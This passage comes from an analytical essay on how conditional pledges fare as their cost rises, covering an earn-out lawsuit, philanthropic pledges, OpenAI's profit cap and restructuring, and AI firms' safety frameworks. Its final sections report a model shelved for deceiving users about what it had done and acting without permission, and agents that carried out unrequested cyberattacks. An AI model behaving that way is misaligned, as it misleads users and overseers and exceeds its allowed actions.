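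The court upheld most of the rest. Once the simple version had been approved through the slower route, later versions could have used the quicker one, so Johnson & Johnson still had to work towards the remaining iPlatform approvals. The ten factors let the company choose between reasonable ways of reaching those approvals, but not sacrifice them to its other business goals.

The court also upheld a finding of fraud. In January 2019 Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, described one $100 million milestone as so certain that the payment was "effective up front". Ten days earlier, the company's deal team had learned that a patient had died in a study of the catheter on which the milestone depended, and that the FDA was investigating. Nobody told Auris until after the sale. The final judgment, for about $811 million, came in January 2026, almost seven years after the companies signed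 the contract. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that won the case, calls it the largest earn-out award in Delaware's history.

The case is encouraging for anyone who would have to enforce a windfall pledge. The trial court based damages on what the milestones were expected to be worth when the parties signed, and the Supreme Court accepted this method for the remaining iPlatform approvals. A court can therefore value a success that the promisor prevented. John Bridge had feared that an English judge would award nothing for a lost windfall because it was too speculative. The Auris milestones were much easier to value than a windfall, since the contract set a payment for each and the company already had working prototypes.

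Damages based on a promise's expected value do less to deter a firm that is considering efficient breach. Johnson & Johnson had promised up to $2.35 billion, and the judgment was for about a third of that. If a firm can escape a duty by paying what the duty was worth at the outset, it has little financial reason to fulfill it once success looks likely.

A windfall pledge could include the same ban on acting to avoid payment, which would cover the sale of a promising technology just before it becomes profitable. It should not include the duty to work towards the milestones, because that would oblige an AI firm to pursue enormous profits.

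### Pledges of personal wealth

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signatories make a nonbinding promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Most were already extremely rich when they signed, so their promises did not depend on unlikely future success. But their fortunes kept growing, which made the promises more expensive.

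In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, examined the 57 American individuals and couples who had signed the Giving Pledge in its first year. It estimated that they had given away roughly $200 billion, mostly to private foundations, which may take decades to spend it. The 32 who were still billionaires had about $900 billion, more than double their combined wealth in 2010 after adjusting for inflation. The group judged that only one living couple among the original signatories, John and Laura Arnold, had already given away half their wealth. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, it counted eight who had met the pledge.

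The living signatories have not broken the pledge, because it allows them to wait until they die. The record of those who have died is more informative, although it covers few people and depends on estimates of what they owned. Wealth can also grow faster than people give it away, so a promise to give a percentage with no timetable can become harder to keep each year the stock market does well.

The binding Founders Pledge is closer to a windfall clause, because entrepreneurs often sign it years before anyone knows whether their company will be worth anything. Members have pledged around $10 billion and given a little over $1 billion, by the organisation's own count. Most members owe nothing until they sell, and some companies will fail, so the gap doesn't measure broken promises, as with earn-outs. The share of members who paid in full after a sale would be a better measure of whether they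 keep the pledge. The pledge falls due at a convenient time, when the founder has just received the money and has a clear record of the amount.

In the letter that accompanied Google's 2004 share offering, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin said they intended to contribute "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" to philanthropy, along with employees' time. The company had earned $106 million the year before, so 1% of its profit was about $1 million. In 2005 it put $90 million into a new foundation and said it would give away three million shares, about 1% of the company at the time of the offering, over up to 20 years.

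By 2015, the annual profit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had reached $16.3 billion, 1% of which was $163 million. Around that time, Google said it gave about $100 million in grants and $1 billion worth of its own products each year. The grants alone were less than 1% of profit, but the grants and products together were far more. The words "in some form" left open whether products counted, and nobody outside the company had a right to insist that they didn't. Founders of AI companies have since made much larger personal pledges that are just as hard to enforce.

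### Which features went with payment

The table sets out how clear each promise was, who could enforce it and what happened.

| Promise | How clear the duty was | Who could enforce it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH's pricing clause | Vague, with no formula | NIH, which didn't want to | Never enforced, then dropped |
| Moderna's patent pledge | Clear scope, unclear end | Nobody, once Moderna withdrew it | Kept for 17 months, then limited to poorer countries |
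| Fair licences for standards | Vague, but comparable licences existed | Manufacturers that used the standard | A court cut one demand from billions of dollars to about $1.8 million a year |
| Auris earn-out | Very detailed | The sellers' representative | Judgment for about $811 million |
| Giving Pledge | Clear share, no timetable | Nobody | Eight of 22 signatories who died had met it |
| Founders Pledge | A set share of a sale | The charity | A little over $1 billion given so far |
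| Google's 1% | Approximate, "in some form" | Nobody | Substantial giving, but compliance is a matter of interpretation |

The two clearest victories went to claimants who had a contract and a lot of their own money at stake. Having such a claimant seems to have mattered more than precise wording. Microsoft won with a promise that said only "reasonable", while Auris's shareholders lost the largest regulatory payment because their contract was so specific about the type of approval. These are only a few cases, and disputes that reach court are not typical. Many patent owners and buyers of companies presumably keep their promises without attracting attention.

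Both winners had also struck a bargain. Auris's shareholders had sold their company, and Microsoft had built products around a standard whose patent owners had promised fair terms. The recipient of a windfall pledge would be asking for a gift, so its position would be closer to that of the people who might have benefited from the NIH clause or Google's 1%. Unlike them, it would have a contract, but judges and the public may have less sympathy for a charity seeking hundreds of billions of dollars than for shareholders seeking the rest of their sale price.

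NIH and Moderna both ended a promise before it could reach its full cost. NIH gave up its right to fair prices because it wanted more partners, and Moderna withdrew while its rivals were still selling vaccines in rich countries. A windfall contract should therefore prevent the firm from changing the terms alone and give the right to enforce them to a body that doesn't need the firm's cooperation for anything else. A research institute that relied on an AI company for computing power, for example, could face the same pressure NIH did to give up its claim.

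## AI companies' profit-sharing promises as profits grew

In 2019, OpenAI promised to limit what its investors could earn. It replaced the promise in 2025, before it had any profit above that limit to hand over. In those six years, the company's value rose from a few billion dollars to about $500 billion, and the point at which the promise would become expensive came closer.

### A cap at a hundred times the stake

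OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and soon needed more money than donors would give. Its GPT-3 model, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn up to an agreed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the multiple was 100.

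TechCrunch explained at the time that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after earning $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the $2 billion above the cap. The nonprofit would receive nothing from that stake if the share came to only $900 million.

Investors could accept this because the cap would probably never affect them. Suppose the investor saw a 90% chance of losing everything, a 9% chance of making ten times the stake and a 1% chance of making 300 times. The expected return would be

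- without a cap, 0.09 × $100 million + 0.01 × $3 billion = $39 million
- with a cap, 0.09 × $100 million + 0.01 × $1 billion = $19 million

The investor still expects nearly double the original $10 million, and the cap makes no difference in 99 cases out of 100. But it halves the expected return, so Bostrom's phrase "substantially costless" doesn't fit a start-up whose value lies mostly in a small chance of enormous success. Some early backers may not have minded. They included technology investor Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, and all of them signed papers saying the company's mission came before their returns.

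OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to fall as the risk fell. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, reports that new caps had fallen to single-digit multiples by 2021. Fahrutdinov reports that Microsoft, the largest investor, put in about $13 billion and originally aimed to make $92 billion, about seven times its stake.

The caps may have started to rise in 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that they would increase by 20% a year from then, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of $1 billion would become $6.2 billion after ten years. An investor below the cap whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it. The nonprofit would have kept its right to profits above the caps, but those profits would have been much smaller.

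OpenAI's 2019 announcement had allowed for changes like this. The company said it was committed "legally and personally" to its mission, but it said only that "we may update our implementation as the world changes" about the structure.

### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace the capped structure with ordinary shares. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), but no longer made sense. This is a weak reason for removing the cap, because if competition keeps any one company's profits down, investors will rarely reach the cap and it costs them little.

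The company's need for money is a better explanation. In its letter to California, OpenAI said that many potential investors in recent rounds had declined because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made near-term changes a condition. *Obsolete* reports that investors in the last two rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by set deadlines. That was also a conditional pledge, but it was far easier to enforce than the promise to the public because it specified an amount and deadlines, and the investors had a strong incentive to claim the money.

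By then OpenAI was also valuable enough that early investors might reach the cap. Ignoring dilution from later share sales, someone who invested when the company was worth $3 billion would reach the cap of 100 times their investment at a company value of $300 billion. At the October 2025 value of $500 billion, the stake would be worth 167 times its cost, and 40% of it would belong to the nonprofit. Dilution would raise the company value needed to reach the cap, perhaps by a lot, but OpenAI's value has kept rising. KTVU's *Live updates* on a 2026 trial put it at $852 billion.

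### What the Foundation received

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of these shareholders now owned ordinary shares with no limit on their value.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. OpenAI has not published the number of shares it covers. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the amount depends on how far the share price exceeds the set price when the warrant expires. This wording suggests that only the price at the end counts. If so, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant if the share price rose twentyfold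 by 2035 but fell to nine times its starting level by 2040.

A tenfold rise in OpenAI's share price would make the company worth about $5 trillion if it issued no more shares. To rise that much in 15 years, the price would have to grow by an average of 16.6% a year.

The Foundation's tax filing, which *The New York Times* obtained, gives some indication of the warrant's size. It valued the Foundation's OpenAI equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Times* story, says the total made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation.

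If 26% of OpenAI was worth $140.2 billion, the whole company was worth about $539 billion. A right to buy a share can't be worth more than the share, so a warrant worth $26.8 billion must cover at least 5% of the company. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to value options, gives a rougher but more useful estimate. If the set price is ten times the October price, the interest rate is 4% and the share price typically moves by 60% a year, the formula implies that the warrant covers about 10% of the company. If the share price typically moves by 40% a year, the estimate is about 22%, and at 80% it is about 7%.

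This estimate assumes the warrant covers 10% of the company. On each share, the Foundation gains the difference between the market price and the set price. If the price reaches 20 times its October level, the gain is half the value of each share, so the warrant is worth about 5% of the company. The warrant can't be worth more than 10% of the company, however high the price goes. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have received every further dollar once investors and employees had all reached their caps.

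### Whether the public gained or lost

Under the exchange, the nonprofit gets more if OpenAI does moderately well and less if it does extraordinarily well. The table illustrates this with invented terms, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps. It assumes that investors and employees could have received up to about $1 trillion in total, and that the nonprofit held 2% of the capped stakes (a figure reported in 2023) as well as the right to any returns above the caps.

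| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share now, with the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $3.1 trillion |

On these assumptions, the Foundation is better off under the new terms if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1.3 trillion. If the only possible outcomes were $500 billion and $10 trillion, the old terms would have had the higher expected value as long as the chance of $10 trillion was above about 2%. The exchange should therefore look like a large loss to the public to someone who expects AI to transform the world economy, and like a gain to someone who expects OpenAI to become another big software company.

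Critics of the restructuring mostly take the first view. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Not For Private Gain, a group that includes a former OpenAI employee, was more careful in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It said it would be pleased if the shares and warrant matched the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, based on the projections OpenAI had shown investors, but it thought this unlikely.

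Some of the critics' best evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements in 2019. The company expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Even if it created only ten times as much, the nonprofit would have been entitled to about 90% of the total. That expectation may have been wrong, but OpenAI used it to explain why the cap served the public.

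One argument for the exchange is that the nonprofit might never have received any excess profits under its old right. OpenAI had warned investors that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. The Foundation's shares have a value today, and it can sell them. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives" and announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

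Supporters can also argue that a capped company would have raised less money and been worth less. In the table, the Foundation's share of a $5 trillion company is now $1.3 trillion, and the old terms would have given it the same amount from a company worth $2.3 trillion. At that scale, the new terms benefit the public only if the cap would have reduced OpenAI's eventual value by more than half. That could have happened if investors had refused to pay for computing power while rivals spent freely, but it is a strong claim because OpenAI had raised billions under the cap.

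The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent only a tiny part of its wealth. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. IT之家 reports that by December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. A private foundation with $167 billion would have to distribute about $8.4 billion a year, but OpenAI describes the Foundation as a public charity, which is exempt from that minimum.

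Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed, because the Foundation's directors oversee safety and would benefit from a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years. This conflict of interest already existed under the old right to excess profits, which rewarded extreme success even more generously. The warrant adds a deadline, which could matter if a delay of a year or two near the end would leave the price just short of the target.

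### What the attorneys general secured

In this case, an official had the power to object on the public's behalf, which is not true of most conditional pledges. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state.

The attorneys general helped change the deal, as did campaigners who had pressed for changes. OpenAI's original proposal, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business and reportedly given it a stake worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimated at 9% to 19% of the company. After negotiations, the nonprofit received 26% and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It also kept a committee that can stop the release of a model.

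The Delaware and California attorneys general published much less about the money in OpenAI's recapitalization than about control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Delaware hired a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and wanted fair financial treatment for the nonprofit. Neither it nor the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives a value for the right to profits above the caps. California agreed not to object to the recapitalization, relying on information from OpenAI, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

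The agreement is binding. Neither side can end it alone, and California can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its right to appoint directors or a move out of California. This notice requirement does not cover a change to the warrant or a sale of the 26% stake. An attorney general could still challenge a bad deal under charity law, but might learn of it only afterwards.

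Some critics doubt that the nonprofit's control means much. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called it "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of a coalition of nonprofits, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that control comes from a special class of share, so the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the company's directors. They also report that California has confirmed it is still investigating OpenAI.

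A private lawsuit achieved less. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused its leaders of abandoning the charity for personal gain, but a federal jury sided with OpenAI in 2026. The attorneys general remain the public's most plausible enforcers, and they have this role only because OpenAI started as a charity. They would have had much less power to intervene if an ordinary company had announced the same cap and then removed it.

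### Microsoft's AGI clause

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI contained another condition that would apply only if OpenAI succeeded. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology, but not AGI, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system. The nonprofit could then choose not to sell it, if that seemed best for humanity. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, AGI looked distant, so Microsoft probably gave up little expected value by accepting the exclusion.

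The AGI trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was badly designed for a deal worth billions, because "most economically valuable work" is hard to measure and OpenAI stood to gain by declaring it had reached AGI. *The Information* reported in 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. Accountants could measure that more easily, but it would have tied the definition of AGI to commercial success.

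The October 2025 agreement removed most of the clause's force. An independent panel must now verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirms one (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030 or until the panel confirms AGI, whichever comes first. In the same agreement, OpenAI secured Microsoft's support for the restructuring. Microsoft therefore gained access to the systems that the original clause had kept from it, while it had a say in whether OpenAI could remove the cap.

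OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated again in April 2026, giving OpenAI more freedom to work with Amazon and Google. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and in May Reuters relayed a report that these payments would be capped at a total of $38 billion. Reuters could not immediately confirm the figure. Fahrutdinov's account of the same report says the cap would save OpenAI about $97 billion by 2030. One advantage of a dollar cap is that the payments can end without anyone having to decide whether AGI has arrived.

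This ceiling on Microsoft's payments looks like the 2019 cap, but the savings go instead to all of OpenAI's shareholders in proportion to their holdings. A 26% stake would entitle the Foundation to about $25 billion of the $97 billion.

### Anthropic's pledges after its share sale

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 gave the shares behind its pledges a public price but did not require its cofounders to give anything, and they can still revoke their promise to give away 80% of their holdings. At the offering price of $83, that 80% was worth $112 billion, which implies about 1.35 billion shares. Each extra dollar on the share price therefore adds about $1.35 billion to the cost of keeping the promise, and a 50% rise would bring the total to $168 billion.

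Employees' pledges place more of an obligation on Anthropic, which matches them at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. At the offering price, a pledge of 1,000 shares becomes a gift worth $332,000 with the higher match and $166,000 with the lower one. The promise became less generous as the company grew, perhaps because Anthropic no longer needed such a strong inducement or because each matching share had become more expensive.

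The company's own charitable fund received its first 5% without any trigger. If the reported baseline is right, a 50% rise from the offering price would let the board add the next 2%, or about 339 million shares, worth $42 billion at that price.

OpenAI's warrant is in some ways the stronger promise, since it gives the Foundation a contractual right to extra shares that OpenAI's directors can't simply decline to issue. But it requires a tenfold rise and a 15-year wait, whereas Anthropic's board could act after a 50% rise. Neither recipient is independent, since Anthropic owns its fund and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

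Both companies have put shares into a charitable vehicle instead of promising part of their future profits. This makes it harder to sell their technology without the charity benefiting.

### What the Windfall Function would collect now

No large AI company has signed the Windfall Clause, but its payment schedule can be applied to technology firms' past profits. Gross world product was about $117 trillion in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, so the 1% rate would apply to profit above $117 billion. The table uses pre-tax profits from the companies' annual accounts, rounded to the nearest billion.

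| Company | Financial year ended | Pre-tax profit | Owed under the Windfall Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | December 2025 | $159 billion | $420 million |
| Nvidia | January 2026 | $141 billion | $240 million |
| Apple | September 2025 | $133 billion | $160 million |
| Microsoft | June 2025 | $124 billion | $70 million |

Amazon and Meta each earned less than $100 billion in 2025 and would owe nothing. Microsoft and Apple have since completed another financial year, and each additional $10 billion of profit would add $100 million to what they owed, minus a small allowance for growth in gross world product.

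The four companies would owe about $890 million between them, or 0.16% of their combined profit. These amounts depend heavily on how profit is defined. Alphabet's profit includes nearly $30 billion of income from outside its ordinary business, much of it from increases in the value of its shares in other companies. Without that income, it would owe about $120 million instead of $420 million.

OpenAI would owe nothing. EconoTimes put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion in November 2026, which would be far below the threshold even if all of it were profit. Yet its investors and employees already hold shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A profit-based pledge collects nothing from this wealth, because share prices reflect expected profits years before a company earns them. Anthropic's $74 billion transfer of shares to its own fund equals roughly 83 years of payments from the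 four companies in the table.

Although these payments would be small, a windfall looks less remote now than it did when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. Only one company would have owed anything in 2018, and now at least four technology companies would. The 20% rate begins at 1% of GWP, or about $1.17 trillion, a little over seven times Alphabet's profit in 2025. Alphabet's pre-tax profit grew by about 24% a year from 2018 to 2025, while GWP grew by between 4% and 5%. If both kept growing at those rates, Alphabet would reach the 20% bracket in about 12 years. Few companies of that size keep growing so fast, but a board considering signing today could no longer assume that the larger payments wouldn't begin until 2060.

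## AI companies' safety promises as capabilities grew

AI companies' safety pledges have been tested more directly than their profit pledges. No company has earned a windfall, but several models have reached or come close to the dangerous capabilities that companies named in advance. As this happened, the companies introduced some of the promised safeguards and rewrote many of the promises.

### Agreeing on the response without agreeing on the risk

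Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment presents if-then commitments as a compromise. Some people think AI will soon be able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, while others think this is very far off or will never happen. Both groups can accept a rule that any model with this ability must have strong safeguards. The first group expects the rule to lead to safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little beyond regular tests.

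Like a profit pledge, an if-then commitment is least burdensome for a firm that thinks the trigger is unlikely, although the firm must still pay to test for it. An earn-out helps a buyer and a seller with different forecasts agree on a price for the same reason.

A company that prepares in time may also lose very little when its obligations take effect. Karnofsky expected companies to forecast when their models would become dangerous and to have safeguards ready by then. Anthropic said its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to be ready for the next level in its policy. A signatory to the Windfall Clause can't reduce what it owes by preparing.

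But a firm that isn't ready may have to hold back its best model while rivals catch up. The Windfall Clause would leave a successful firm with more than half of its profit, whereas a long pause could keep a firm from succeeding. How much a firm loses by pausing also depends on what rivals do in the meantime, which nobody can know when the firm makes the pledge.

The firm usually also decides whether its own pledge has been triggered. Karnofsky suggested that a model has crossed the line if it would give a college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A company has to judge this from much easier tests, most of which it designs and runs itself. Karnofsky recommended acting when tests suggest a model is near the line, and he hoped that outside auditors and eventually regulators would check the results. He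 did not expect voluntary commitments alone to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### What became of the White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, a condition that the next generation of leading models was almost certain to meet.

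The White House set up no system for checking whether companies complied. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked for themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

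| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Nine others, including IBM and Nvidia | 37–53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was about 53%. They did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies got full marks there only because they made no models that generate either.

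These scores reflect what companies disclosed as much as what they did. A company could protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. High scores don't prove that the promises worked either. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway, but none got the point for helping citizens understand AI. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. The same problem made the 33/50 pollution programme hard to judge.

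The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, each promising to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds of intolerable risk, explain how the company had chosen them and give examples of situations that would cross them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. If all 12 were Seoul signatories, that is 60% of the total. Publishing a framework is the easy part of the promise, and each company still decides for itself whether its models have crossed the thresholds it set.

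### What happened near the thresholds

Anthropic activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, though it had not established this. That July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that threshold. Both companies acted on uncertain evidence, as supporters of if-then commitments wanted. Because the safeguards were ready, neither company had to hold back its product for long.

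Meanwhile, Anthropic kept changing its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table draws on the list of revisions published by Anthropic (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set safety levels, with a pause in training if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the one for automated AI research in two |
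| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removed the commitment to pause and added public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI research and Anthropic's freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
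| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Some of these changes are what one would expect from a company learning to test for dangers nobody had tested for before. Others reduced a duty shortly before it would have applied. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the company first had to meet it. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests after one set finished three days late, and said that rushing those tests would have made them worse.

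The biggest change also came as a trigger approached. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by a person who led the rewrite, says its author had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the timing may be less suspicious than it looks.

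OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The 2023 version barred OpenAI from deploying any model that scored above "medium" after mitigation. The new version dropped the two lowest grades and lets OpenAI deploy a model with "high" capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. This is a reasonable change, because a model with dangerous capabilities can still be safe to offer with good safeguards. But it replaced a fairly simple rule with a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient.

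The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses for early voluntary commitments, so that a careful company would not have to pause development while less careful competitors moved ahead.

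### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its first policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

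The safeguards Anthropic recommends for AI developers can be much stronger than those it promises to adopt itself. One of the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a model that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, create chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong case that it won't significantly increase the risk of such a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on the research institute RAND's scale, which is designed to withstand most attacks by capable states. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, and research on the most worrying threats. It aspires to the higher standard but says it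 "cannot commit" to it unilaterally.

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The race model supports part of this reasoning, since a leader that takes too many precautions can lose to a rival that takes fewer.

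But Anthropic knew about its rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and it acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while the others keep going, had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and waited to see whether it needed the escape clause. OpenAI likewise removed its profit cap before it had to hand over any money. Both companies gave up their promises when keeping them had begun to look burdensome, as time inconsistency predicts.

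*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The piece accepts that many people nonetheless thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In a discussion of the piece on the LessWrong forum, a commenter objected that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and had said only that it might change as they learned more. The commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

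Both accounts can be true. Moderna's patent pledge also came with small print that mattered more than most readers realised. For outsiders deciding how much to rely on the next pledge, the harm is much the same whether a company broke its promise or used a clause that few people had noticed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some critics now consider all such commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make one if Anthropic can't. Calling them all worthless goes too far, since Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced the safeguards they had promised in 2025. A fairer conclusion is that companies have kept promises to add protections but have been unwilling to stay bound by a promise to stop.

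The new policy gives outsiders more to check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and it aims to have independent experts review these reports. Its safety goals are public, although it calls them "not hard commitments". Regular reporting would make it harder for Anthropic to drop a goal quietly, as many companies did with their climate targets.

### The model OpenAI shelved

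On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

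OpenAI gave up a model that was better than its earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. The loss was real but probably limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

An earlier pledge probably did not require OpenAI to shelve the model. OpenAI's framework has triggers for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, whereas the faults Jain described were in the model's behaviour. If the model also had a "high" capability, the framework would have required adequate safeguards, and an untrustworthy model might have failed that requirement. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but that bar could have been either a public commitment or an internal standard.

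OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, and the company would bear some of the blame for any damage. That summer, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Another episode soon afterwards could have been very expensive. The decision is therefore better evidence that OpenAI will avoid harm that would also hurt the company than that it will keep a promise against its own interests. Chemical companies likewise seem to have done more about accidents in their own plants than about routine pollution.

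### Anthropic's six-week delay

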